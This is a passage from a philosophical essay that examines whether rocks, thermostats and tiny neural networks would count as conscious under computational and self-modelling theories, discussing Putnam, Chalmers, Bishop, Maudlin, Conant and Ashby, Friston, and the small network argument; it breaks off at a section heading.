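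For example, suppose a program has two parts, and the left part must always copy the value the right part had a moment earlier. During the actual run, the rock's left half is in physical state l₁ while its right half is in r₁, and later they are in l₂ and r₂. We can label these states so that the copying seems to work. But the rule also covers l₁ together with r₂, a combination that never occurred. The left half would then have to enter a state labelled with the same value as r₂, and nothing about an ordinary rock makes one half follow the other in this way.

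The freedom to relabel does not help much either. If an object has ten regions with two physical states each, there are 10! ways to assign regions to parts and 2¹⁰ ways to choose which physical states count as 1, which makes about 3.7 billion labellings. There are about 10³⁰⁸² possible rules for ten two-valued parts, so under all of these labellings together the object implements only a tiny fraction of the rules. A rock's regions have far more than two physical states, so there are more ways to group them, but each additional state we use adds combinations that must also behave correctly.

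Chalmers admits that his account still allows some false implementations in principle. Imagine a system with three parts, each of which records the complete previous state of all three. Every combination of values then leaves a unique record, and we can label the records to fit any rule. But the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. No rock could work like this, but Chalmers thinks a good definition should exclude even this system. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition instead of a collection of special cases, and leaves the details to others.

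He also suspects that his requirement of separate regions is too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves values around as space becomes free, so a part of the program may have no fixed region, even though the computer is plainly running the program. A better definition would have to relax the requirement without again counting the clock and dial as running the program.

### Whether the mapping does the computing

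We can write down the mapping for Putnam's rock only if we already know which states the program goes through, and to know that we have to run the program somewhere else. Douglas Hofstadter objected on these grounds that pairing a program with an object after the event is not science. Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, answers that real computers need mappings too, since no measurement of a circuit reveals the value of a variable unless we know that five volts stands for "true". He adds that if a robot runs the same program again on the same input, we can write the mapping in advance.

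Bishop is right about the timing, but he overlooks a difference between the two mappings. A short key such as "five volts means true" lets us decode every later step of a real computer's work, including steps nobody has calculated. The rock's mapping needs a separate entry for each interval, and to write the entry for the rock's eighth state, we have to work out the program's eighth state ourselves. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to consciousness in digital machines, remarks that with the right mapping one could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and see the correct pictures. The converter between them would then have to contain the pictures or a program that produces them.

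A natural constraint is that the mapping must be much simpler than the computation it is supposed to reveal. This would deal with several of the cases that trouble Chalmers. To find which state of the prime-testing program corresponds to a list of recorded inputs, we would have to run the program on that list. Working out the mapping for the system with tripling records would also require doing the computation itself.

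The constraint looks odd as a condition on consciousness, though, because it concerns how easily an outsider can read a system, whereas an experience is supposed to exist for the system itself. A computer that scrambles its memory with a key that everyone has lost may be almost impossible to read, but it is still running its program. It is better to treat a simple mapping as evidence that the structure is in the object and was not put there by the interpreter. The scrambled computer has the structure, although the evidence for it is hard to obtain.

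### Whether unused transitions can matter to experience

Chalmers excludes the rock because of what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. Many people, however, find it natural to think that experience depends only on what actually happens. Campero and colleagues report Colin Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by silencing neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway.

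Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, turns this thought into an argument. He starts with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a brake holds it. The wheel's rule branches because its next position depends on the brake. If we specify that the brake is off throughout, the wheel goes through its positions in a fixed order. In the same way, any program with a known input over a limited time reduces to a single unbranching sequence of states, and Putnam's method can find such a sequence in any object whose states do not repeat. Bishop concedes that the object does not implement the whole program. He claims only that it goes through the same sequence, and that this is enough to produce whatever experience the program would have produced.

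To support the claim, he imagines a conscious robot, R1, that looks steadily at a red square and reports its colour. At every branch in R1's program, an engineer deletes the option that R1 does not take. After enough deletions R1 has become R2, which can only run through its fixed sequence. If R2 has no experience, the experience must have faded or stopped somewhere along the way. But each deletion removes only something that was never going to operate. Bishop finds it incredible that removing an unused piece of program could dim the robot's experience of red, and in *Dancing with Pixies* he calls the idea a form of dualism. Since he thinks that conscious rocks are absurd, he concludes that no program is enough for consciousness. (A reader who is willing to find consciousness everywhere could accept the rocks instead.)

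According to Bishop, Chalmers responded that R1 is sensitive to its input and R2 is not. Bishop replies by imagining a camera fault that leaves the memory storing R1's visual image permanently filled with a red square. R1 will now report red whatever is in front of it, but its program and data are the same as before, so its experience should be the same. This seems right, but the fault leaves the program's branches intact. If the memory held a blue square instead, R1 would respond to it. Chalmers similarly points out that the visual cortex of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed would still respond if stimulated. The engineer's deletions remove this inner sensitivity, so the broken camera cannot show that the deletions are harmless.

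Deleting branches also does not turn the clockwork robot into something like the rock, an object whose states someone has sorted into groups. However many branches the engineer deletes, the robot still has a memory and a processor, and each state of the one still helps to cause the next state of the other. Bishop reaches the rock because he specifies from the start that R2 produces its states from an arbitrary physical system by Putnam's mapping. If we grant everything he says about deletion, a clockwork robot could be conscious, which is surprising but much less so than a conscious rock.

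The deletions still raise a problem for Chalmers, but a defender can reply that an unused transition can matter without acting on anything. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, without any influence from the possible fall. Similarly, having a certain self-model may partly consist in how the system would respond if its own states were different. Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theory already counts inactive elements, and that an artificial neuron that doesn't fire can carry information. They also cite Fekete and Edelman, who hold that anyone who makes experience depend on unrealised possibilities should explain how it does so. The comparison with fragility does not supply that explanation, because fragility is only a matter of what would happen, whereas a pain seems to be happening now.

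Peter Fletcher objected to Bishop that a machine recognises a sentence only if it would have reacted differently to other sentences. Bishop accepts that recognition may require this but denies that experience does. A self-modelling theorist need not accept this distinction. If experience consists in using a self-model, and using a self-model is an ability like recognising a sentence, then experience also depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Bishop therefore needs an independent argument that experience differs from recognition in this respect, and his main one is the argument about deletion.

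### Maudlin's Olympia

Tim Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) makes a related argument that does not depend on the claim that every object runs every program. As the handbook chapter *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) explains, Maudlin presupposes that requirements about counterfactuals are enough to rule that claim out. Chalmers's reply to Putnam therefore does not affect Maudlin's argument.

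Maudlin begins with a Turing machine, a device that moves back and forth along a tape and changes the symbols on it according to a rule. He replaces the tape with a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. A mailing-list post, *Re: Implementation*, describes how he then builds a second machine, Olympia, from a record of a single run of the first, such as one during which it is supposed to have a toothache. He rearranges the troughs in the order the first machine visited them and uses pipes to connect those that stand for the same place on the original tape. Olympia's mechanism can then move steadily along the row, filling and emptying troughs according to the record, without responding to what any trough contains.

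Olympia by itself seems too simple to be computing anything, because it could not handle a different input. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* describes how Maudlin then adds a complete working copy of the original machine, called Klara, at each point where the input could have differed, ready to take over if it does. The enlarged Olympia responds correctly to every input, so it seems to run the program and, on a computational theory, to have the toothache. But on the actual run the copies do nothing, and the other parts move just as they did before the copies were added.

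A computational theorist has to say that Olympia is in pain only with the idle copies, that Olympia is in pain even without them, or that running a program is not enough for pain. The first conflicts with the principle that two systems with the same physical activity have the same experiences. The second implies that a device that merely repeats a recording can be conscious.

Valerie Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. An algorithm covers every possible input, while an actual computation is a particular series of events, so a defender of computational theories could attribute the pain to the events alone. The defender would then need a reason to say that Olympia's events were of the wrong kind from the beginning, since otherwise the simple Olympia would be in pain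 too.

Chalmers suggests that running a program may require a uniform mechanism. In the original machine, the same mechanism reads a trough and reacts to it at every step, whatever the trough contains. The enlarged Olympia handles the recorded run with prearranged troughs and everything else with a collection of Klaras. It is the kind of patchwork that Chalmers wants to exclude, even though it satisfies all the conditionals. If a uniform mechanism is necessary, then neither version of Olympia runs the program, and the theorist does not have to say that the idle copies create a pain. But this reply relies on a condition that nobody in this exchange has stated precisely. The theorist also has to explain why uniformity should matter to experience, beyond the fact that it excludes Olympia. Chalmers mentions Maudlin only in a note, where he says that the argument needs a full treatment.

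### Whether computation needs an interpreter

The standard response to Putnam and Searle has been to restrict what counts as implementing a computation. Paul Schweizer's *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who have replied, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Mark Sprevak, and reports that they generally accept that an unrestricted mapping account would ruin the computational theory of mind. They add restrictions to try to save the theory.

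Searle expected such conditions to rule out his wall, but thought this would make no difference to his deeper claim that computation is not a feature of the physical world. A voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks of it. If Searle is right, a brain's computations exist only relative to an observer, so they cannot explain how observers came to exist.

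Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends a similar claim in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He describes computation as a "mapmaker-dependent description", which requires an experiencing agent to divide continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. On this view, a computer could simulate consciousness but could not have it merely by running a program. Lerchner says the paper does not represent his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Computation enables action*, calls it absurd to suppose that conscious machines are impossible, and says that biological brains are not magical. Lerchner could agree about brains, since the abstract of *The Abstraction Fallacy* allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution,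 though never because of its program.

Chalmers's answer to Searle also applies to Lerchner. An observer can choose which mapping to consider, but not whether any mapping satisfies all the strong conditionals. On this account, implementation depends on which physical states cause which others, so it resembles pumping more than Searle allows.

Campero and colleagues discuss a circuit that seems to give the observer a larger role. It outputs five volts when both of its inputs are at five volts, and zero volts otherwise. The circuit computes AND if five volts means "true", and OR if zero volts does. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading applies. But the output voltage depends on the input voltages in the same way under both readings, and Chalmers can say that the circuit implements both automata. A theorist who holds that experience depends on this pattern of dependence does not need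 an observer to choose the labels.

Lerchner's remark about continuous processes is harder to answer completely. A transistor in a working computer spends most of its time near one of two voltages whether or not anyone is watching, so dividing its voltages into two states is not arbitrary. Brain activity divides less cleanly into states. Chalmers also gave up the idea that an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could exclude Putnam's groups, so he must rely entirely on the strong conditionals, the separate regions and whatever improves on them. Still, Lerchner's conclusion requires the claim that only an experiencing agent can make such a division real. A theorist who accepts Chalmers's account would deny this, since the conditionals would be true of a computer in an empty universe.

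Seth rejects the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, but he also denies that everything implements computations. He distinguishes describing a process in terms of information from finding a system that processes information. So a critic can reject computational functionalism without accepting that rocks run programs.

Curtis-Trudel proposes a different compromise. He argues that even if every object implements every automaton under some description, the claim that an object implements a particular one can be informative relative to the description that matters in a given context. This may be all a scientist needs to explain how a brain adds numbers. It does not help a theory of consciousness much, because whether someone is in pain should not depend on the context in which other people describe her.

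Oron Shagrir raises a more troublesome problem, which arises even without an interpreter. He argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one physical system to implement several different complex automata at the same time. If running a suitable program is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this for a computer that runs two intelligent programs at once, and suggests attributing a mind to the pair of system and program instead of to the system alone. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the claim that computation is enough for a mind. They could be a particular problem for self-modelling theories, because one automaton might contain a self-model while another, realised by the same matter at the same time, did not.

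An ordinary rock does not run the program of a mind if that program has separate parts that must affect one another in the right way. But the rule of a combinatorial-state automaton specifies only the values of its parts and how they depend on each other, not whether one part represents another. If the third part of a ten-part machine always copies the seventh, the third might be a model of the seventh, a spare copy or a useless by-product, and a self-modelling theorist needs some further fact to decide which.

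## What makes a physical state a model, and a model of oneself

One part of a machine does not model another merely by always copying it. The further requirements depend on the meaning of "model", a word people use for relations of very different strength. Four meanings cover most arguments about trivial systems. In each, M is a state that can vary, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and T is its target, such as the temperature of the air.

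1. Covariation: M models T if M varies reliably with T.
2. Structural resemblance: M models T if the states of M are related to one another in the same pattern as the states of T.
3. Use in guiding behaviour: M models T if a system acts on M as a stand-in for T.
4. A function that allows error: M models T if M has the job of matching T, so that M is wrong when it fails to match.

One test case is the warm stone from the campfire, where M is its surface temperature and T is its core temperature. Another is an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends as it warms and breaks a contact when the room is warm enough, turning off the heater.

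The last case is an electronic thermostat that monitors its own sensor. It has to keep a room at 19°C, but with age its sensor has begun to read 0.6 degrees too high. Without a correction, it would let the room settle at 18.4°C. The thermostat therefore stores an estimate of the drift and subtracts it from every reading. Once a day it connects the sensor circuit to a reference resistor that ought to give a reading of exactly 20°C, and updates the estimate:

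new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reference reading − 20 − old estimate)

If the reference reading is 20.6 and the estimate starts at 0.2, the estimate will be 0.4 after one day, 0.5 after two and 0.55 after three.

| Reading | Warm stone | Strip thermostat | Self-correcting thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation | Yes: the surface tracks the core | Yes: the bend tracks the temperature of the strip and of the room | Yes: the estimate tracks the sensor's drift |
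| Structural resemblance | Yes: a hotter surface goes with a hotter core | Yes: a greater bend goes with a higher temperature | Yes: a larger estimate goes with a larger drift |
| Use in guiding behaviour | No | Yes, mainly of the room | Yes, of the room and of its own sensor |
| A function that allows error | No | Yes, of the room | Yes, of the room and of its own sensor |

### Tracking and resemblance

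Covariation is too weak to make one state a model of another, because it holds between too many things. The temperature of the stone's surface tracks the temperature of its core, but it also tracks the heat left in the stone and the time since it left the fire. The core tracks the surface equally well, so each would be a model of the other. Covariation also can't account for misrepresentation, since if rain chills the surface, the two temperatures only become less closely related.

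Tomasik applies this reading without restriction when he remarks that any event could count as a thought about whatever influenced it. On the website Reducing Suffering, he gives the example of seeing a cloud. We would normally call seeing the cloud first-order processing, and the thought "I see a cloud" a second-order thought. But if we count the cloud as part of an extended mind, its movement becomes the first-order process and seeing it becomes a thought about that process. Something earlier moved the cloud, so we could call its movement a higher-order thought too. Tomasik takes such cases as evidence that self-reflection comes in degrees. They are a problem for a theory that uses self-modelling to separate conscious from unconscious states, because the unconscious processes in a brain also influence one another and so, on this reading, could count as thoughts about one another.

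Structural resemblance sounds more demanding. The mathematician Max Newman showed how little it requires in a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. According to Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, a set A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if there is a one-to-one pairing f between their members such that, for any x and y in A:

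x has R to y if and only if f(x) has S to f(y)

His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two who know each other has the same structure as the group, though being joined by a line otherwise has nothing in common with knowing someone.

The difficulty is that a set has every structure that its number of members allows. We can divide a stone into a core, a middle layer and a surface. The middle touches the core and the surface, which do not touch each other. Suppose we also pick three mineral grains from anywhere in the same stone, one white and two black. The white grain differs in colour from both black grains, which do not differ in colour from each other. If we pair the middle layer with the white grain, and the core and the surface with the black ones, then two layers touch exactly when their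 grains differ in colour. On the resemblance reading, the stone therefore contains a model of its own layers.

The colours are convenient but not necessary. Three grains form three pairs, and each pair may be related or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns. We can produce any of them by defining a relation that holds only within the pairs we choose. Putnam similarly grouped a rock's states in whatever way matched a program.

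Newman considers the reply that a relation defined by a list is "fictitious" and only real relations should count. He answers that real relations are easy to find too. If three events are named by Greek letters and a fourth by a Roman letter, the fourth has the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" to each of the others, which do not have it to one another. A defender of Russell would then have to claim that such relations are trivial and the true one is important. But Russell held that we know only the structure of the relations between unperceived events, so he had no way of telling which were important.

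Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the argument. If Russell's view is that we know only that some suitable relations exist, then we know only how many objects there are. If we know the structure of the relations between the objects, though not which objects they are, our knowledge is far from trivial. A self-modelling theorist can avoid Newman's problem similarly by specifying which relations have to match. We can examine stones and brains directly, so the theorist can disregard the colours of grains.

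However, specifying the relation does not exclude the stone. Suppose that at three successive times its core is at 80, 60 and 40 degrees, and its surface is at 50, 40 and 30. "Hotter than" is an ordinary physical relation, and it puts both series in the same order. The core's cooling also causes the surface's cooling. The resemblance therefore does not depend on a contrived choice of labels.

### Acting on a stand-in

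If a system uses M as a stand-in for T, it responds to a change in M in a way that would suit a change in T. We can test this by changing M and leaving T alone. If we hold a lit match under the thermostat's strip in a cold room, the heater turns off, as it would in a warm room. If we enter a drift of 0.6 in the electronic thermostat's memory when its sensor is accurate, the thermostat will make the room 0.6 degrees too warm, because it is compensating for a fault the sensor does not have.

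If someone cools the stone's surface with a wet cloth, the surface draws more heat out of the core. If the surface stood in for the core, the stone would behave as though its core had cooled, and less heat would flow outwards. The surface therefore has its own effect on the flow of heat, opposite to the effect of a change in the core.

A well-known theorem seems to show that models of this kind are everywhere. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose actions R combine with events S in the rest of the system to produce outcomes Z. They count the regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

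H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from events (S) to actions (R), so it always responds to the same event with the same action.

Suppose every day is cold and the regulator turns on the heating at random, so the room is warm on half the days and chilly on the other half. The entropy is 1 bit. If the regulator heats the room on three days out of four, the entropy falls to about 0.81 bits, and if it heats the room every day, the entropy is zero. In general, if a regulator responds to one event with two actions that have different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only between actions with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby remove this variation by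 choosing one action for each event, which gives the mapping h.

In this proof, "model" means only that the mapping h exists, so the regulator need not contain a picture of anything. h may even assign the same action to every event. The theorem also doesn't rule out an unnecessarily complicated regulator that does equally well without such a mapping. Success here means low entropy, so a regulator that never turned on the heating would count as successful if the room were always chilly, because the entropy would be zero.

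Conant and Ashby knew how broadly the word "model" can be applied. They begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about one hundredth of its size, then turn to a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map that preserves only the connections. They find no natural boundary between models and other things, and remark that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions.

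### A model that an observer ascribes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general theorem with a different notion of model. Their agent has states x, and its environment has states y. An observer chooses a "good set" G of pairs (x, y), those in which the observer regards the agent as succeeding. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of pairs that the combined system never leaves once it is in one of them. The observer can then use R to assign beliefs to the agent:

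ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, in the sense that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that the old belief, the action and the reading leave possible.

For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on if the sensor reads 19 or less and off if it reads 20 or more. If the good set contains every combination in which the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, the pairs (on, 19) and (off, 20) form a set within it that the system never leaves, because each leads to the other. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing, when the heater is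 on, that the room is at 19 degrees, and when the heater is off, that it is at 20.

This theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it has one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They hold that a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer could ascribe different goals and beliefs to the same object. But the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the object.

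A stone can have a less trivial model than a doorstop. Suppose the air changes temperature slowly enough that a stone outdoors stays within five degrees of it. The pairs of stone and air temperatures that differ by no more than five degrees then form a set that the system never leaves. An observer who treats this set as the good set can interpret a stone at 12°C as believing that the air is between 7 and 17°C, a belief that changes as the stone warms. Virgo and colleagues suggest a further difference by describing the detective as "intertwined" with the environment through complex feedback in both directions. The stone has almost no effect on the air and does nothing that depends on its temperature being close to the air's. But they do not fully explain what makes a model non-trivial, so their theorem by itself does not exclude the stone.

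### Models that can be wrong

The use criterion also has a weakness, because it can make each link in a causal chain a model of the previous link. If someone pushes the strip thermostat's contact shut, the heater comes on, as it would if the strip had straightened. By this criterion, the contact stands in for the strip, so the thermostat has a model of one of its own parts. We would not normally say this, because the contact's function is to carry current to the heater. A contact that sticks is defective, but it doesn't misrepresent the strip. The strip does have the function of matching the room's temperature, so a corroded strip that stays bent in a cold room misrepresents that temperature.

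This is why the fourth reading adds a function. A state can then be a model even if it does not track its target at all, just as a stopped clock still has the function of showing the time. The stone's surface cannot fail in this way because it has no such function.

Functions usually come from design or evolution, and Virgo and colleagues treat the good set similarly. A robot's good set is part of its designer's specification, while an organism's stands in for what a biologist knows or supposes about its evolutionary history. Their account also allows for an agent whose model is wrong about how its environment behaves, or that is no longer in its natural environment.

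Design and history are an awkward basis for a theory of consciousness, though. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble an exact copy of the self-correcting thermostat, nobody would have designed the copy and evolution would not have shaped it. On a strictly historical account, its stored number would therefore have no function and could not be wrong. If a self-model with a function were enough for consciousness, the factory-made thermostat could be conscious while its physical duplicate was not. A theorist who finds this implausible could instead explain error by what the system does now. Whatever its origin, the self-correcting thermostat compares its estimate with a reference reading and reduces the difference. However, it cannot detect drift in the reference resistor itself.

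Virgo and colleagues mention a biological alternative, in which the goals that matter most belong to an organism that maintains itself through its metabolism. This would exclude both thermostats, since neither repairs itself or depends on the room's temperature to survive. It would also add a requirement unrelated to self-modelling, and its defender would have to explain why a model needs a metabolism to be about something.

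### Body, processing and subject

A model can be about the system that contains it in at least three senses. It may represent the system's body, the system's processing, or the system as a subject that perceives and acts.

Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow regulating its temperature. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. If icy air blows over the cow, its nervous system detects the cold at the skin, and it produces extra heat before its blood has cooled. But regulating one's own body does not automatically require a model of oneself. Virgo and colleagues point out that their theorem assigns an agent a model of its environment even when the agent regulates its own internal state. The cow's response to icy air depends on information about the weather as well as about the cow.

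The drift estimate is about the thermostat's own processing, because it represents how far the thermostat's measurements are from the true temperature. Higher-order thoughts and Graziano's attention schema are also about a system's own processing, although they are far richer than a single number.

Modelling oneself as a subject requires something more. Suppose a shopper looks at a security screen and sees a woman with an open handbag. She doesn't realise that she is the woman, so she doesn't close her bag. She has a detailed, accurate representation of herself but doesn't represent it as being of herself. The self-models in Metzinger's and McDermott's theories are of this kind. The thermostat doesn't have the shopper's problem, because its circuits apply the estimate to the only sensor it has, so it doesn't need to represent whose sensor it is.

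On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik asks what a self could be other than a collection of representations that refer to other internal parts of a computational system. This definition leaves out what the shopper lacks. He also asks whether a fish and a scientist together become conscious when the scientist watches the fish's brain on a scanner, since he sees no fundamental difference between a signal from one neuron to another and light from a screen. The two differ by the criterion of use. The fish has not gained a model of itself because it does not use the image to swim, even though the scientist may use it to write a paper.

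### Inferring one's own actions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a mathematical framework, the free energy principle, that describes things as if they inferred the causes of what happens at their boundaries. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, use it to classify "particles", their word for things of any size. They divide the world into external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. The sensory and active states form a boundary called a Markov blanket. Apart from random fluctuations, each kind of state changes in a way that depends only on certain others:

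dη/dt = f(η, s, a)

ds/dt = f(η, s, a)

da/dt = f(s, a, μ)

dμ/dt = f(s, a, μ)

External and internal states therefore influence each other only through the boundary. Under suitable conditions, the most likely course of the internal states corresponds to a probability distribution over what is happening outside. Friston and colleagues interpret this correspondence as inference.

Friston and colleagues call a particle inert if it has no active states and active if it has some. A conservative particle is an active one whose random fluctuations are negligible. A strange particle is a conservative one whose active states affect its internal states (μ) only through its sensory states (s), so that dμ/dt = f(s, μ). Its internal states then correspond to probabilities about its own actions as well as about the outside world, and Friston and colleagues describe such a particle as inferring its own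 actions.

They argue that their definitions rule out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because only active particles could show any sign of inference. But a warm stone appears to have active states. Its outer layer can be s, the layer beneath it a, and its core μ. Heat passes between the air and the outer layer, between the two layers, and between the inner layer and the core. The equations allow all these dependences, and the core affects the air through the two layers, so the distinction between inert and active particles does not clearly separate stones from animals.

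The definition of a strange particle excludes the stone if heat moves through it only by conduction. Two regions in contact warm or cool each other, so each affects the other directly. The core cannot touch a sensory layer, because it would then affect that layer directly, and μ does not appear in the second equation. The core must therefore touch an active layer to exchange any heat, but that layer would then affect the core directly, which the definition forbids.

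In a thermostat, by contrast, influences run one way. The heater warms the room, the room warms the sensor, and the sensor changes the stored reading, but the heater does not change the reading directly. An electronic thermostat therefore seems to have the pattern of dependence a strange particle needs, although it would also have to meet the other conditions. Friston and colleagues concede that sentient behaviour, as they define it, can be so elementary that it is trivial, and they give a thermostat as an example of the weak kind.

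Friston and colleagues connect strange particles with a sense of selfhood, but a strange particle can infer its own actions without recognising itself as their source. In their example, an observer sees a fish searching for food, while the fish believes only that it happens to move through the water in a way that brings food to its mouth. The fish could learn to recognise that it controls its movements, but being a strange particle does not guarantee this. Friston and colleagues suggest that agents who recognise themselves as the source of their actions may need deeper models, with beliefs about how uncertain their beliefs are.

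Like Virgo and colleagues, they claim only that a particle looks as if it is making inferences, because the boundary hides its internal states from an outsider. They also mention the complete class theorem, which says that for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs would make the behaviour optimal. If behaviour were the only evidence, we could attribute beliefs to almost anything. A related problem is that we chose where to draw the stone's layers, and a boundary in the statistics of some chosen variables need not separate a subject from its surroundings.

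A stone does not model itself if a model has to guide behaviour or be capable of error, and more internal structure would not change this unless the stone used that structure. The self-correcting thermostat meets both requirements, because it has a state about its own processing that changes what it does and that it corrects when wrong. A critic can therefore use this thermostat, instead of a rock, against any theory on which a model of one's own processing is enough for consciousness. It does not refute a theory that requires a model of oneself as a subject, unless a machine nearly as simple could have that too.

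## Small machines that model themselves

The self-correcting thermostat represents its own sensor with a single number. Other machines, some in philosophers' examples and some in ordinary data centres, have self-models about as small.

### The small network argument

The best-known argument from small machines began with theories about brain activity, not self-models. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, considered several types of neural processing that scientists had proposed as the basis of consciousness. For each type, they described a tiny network that carries it out.

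| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals return to the neurons they came from | Two neurons, each connected to the other | 2 |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons that fire together | 3 |
| Winner-take-all competition | Three competing neurons, three that supply their input, and one that controls vigilance | 7 |
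| Complexity, on a measure by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman | Three weakly connected groups of three neurons | 9 |

They add that a thermostat is a standard example of a device that links perception to action, and that two neurons could do its job, one sensing the temperature and the other turning the heater on and off.

The nine-neuron network takes some ingenuity. Tononi and Edelman's measure looks for a cluster of neurons that has only loose connections to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of internal states. Weak links between the three groups provide the loose connections. To provide the repertoire, Herzog and colleagues give each neuron 2ᵖ possible states, which p binary digits can describe. The three neurons in a group agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, and on each later digit in half the time of the one before. The whole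 process takes:

100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200(1 − 2⁻ᵖ) milliseconds

This is less than 200 milliseconds however large p is, so the repertoire can be as rich as we like. Real neurons would soon be too slow, because the tenth vote would have to finish in about 0.2 milliseconds and a single nerve impulse lasts about one. So the example shows that the measure allows a tiny system to score highly, but not that anyone could build one from nerve cells. A theorist who claims that a high score is enough for consciousness in any system still has to answer the example.

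Herzog and colleagues conclude that these types of processing are at best necessary for consciousness. How much this damages a theory depends on whether its author claimed anything stronger. Stephen Grossberg, who developed the winner-take-all model, holds that all conscious states are resonant, meaning roughly that the neurons involved sustain one another's activity. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that he has not claimed that all resonant states are conscious, so seven neurons resonating without consciousness would not contradict his theory. Their conclusion is a bigger problem for Victor Lamme, because they interpret him as claiming that recurrent processing is sufficient, and he is willing to grant small networks a faint consciousness.

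Besides more neurons or more complex connections, a defender might require attention or intelligence. Herzog and colleagues reply that a network can acquire attention through one extra input from a second small group of neurons. On intelligence, they point out that a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2.

None of the networks in the table models itself. Herzog and colleagues extend the argument to higher-order theories in one sentence, which also covers theories about a particular type of synapse and about living tissue as such. They don't describe a network for higher-order theories or give a count. Anyone who wants to use the argument against self-modelling theories has to supply an example of a network that models itself.

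### A test for theories of consciousness

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, made the argument one of four tests, which they applied to 13 theories. A theory faces the small network argument if it implies that some network of fewer than ten neurons is conscious. The theory's defenders must then either accept that conclusion and give a principled account of which systems are conscious, or find what the theory has left out. Another test concerns which systems other than awake humans a theory counts as conscious.

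According to Doerig and colleagues, the small network argument threatens global workspace theory, since two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would have the structure the theory requires. They think it also threatens Grossberg's theory and predictive processing theory, which explains perception through the brain's predictions of its own input. The argument applies to integrated information theory too, but that theory's supporters accept the result. A theory can agree with experiments and still be open to the argument. When people see a different image with each eye, the two images take turns in consciousness, and a model with six neurons explains this alternation. Doerig and colleagues regard it as a model of the alternation and not of consciousness.

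They argue that what higher-order thought theory implies about small networks depends on what counts as a thought. If a thought is only a second stage of processing that represents an earlier one, the theory implies that any two-stage computer program is conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday human sense, small networks are not counterexamples, but the theorist has to explain which other creatures and machines have thoughts.

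Doerig and colleagues find a similar choice in Graziano's attention schema theory. They think the small network argument probably does not apply to it, because the system has to represent what attention is as well as what it is directed at, which plausibly takes some complexity. But they warn that the argument may apply after all if someone defines the schema computationally, for example as a map of where the system has enhanced its processing. They suspect the problem is general, since a precise definition tends to admit small networks and a vague one leaves it unclear which systems qualify.

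That is a fair description of many current theories, but it doesn't prove that every precise definition has a trivial instance. The only way to find out whether a definition has one is to try to build it, which Doerig and colleagues do not do for either of the self-modelling theories.

SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness* argues that the test is unfair to global workspace, higher-order and predictive theories, because they are meant to supplement neuroscience by explaining why brain-like systems are conscious, not to stand alone. Integrated information theory does claim to stand alone, so the test is fair to it. Most neuroscientists probably do use the other theories as supplements, but "brain-like" is then an extra condition. Two connected neurons are like a brain in some respects, so the theorist has to say which respects count.

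SelfAwarePatterns also rejects Doerig and colleagues' complaint that Graziano's theory gives no guidance about other systems, because Graziano has written about artificial systems with their own attention schemas. If so, the complaint about vagueness is weaker, but a small machine with an attention schema becomes a more serious problem for the theory.

### A five-line attention schema

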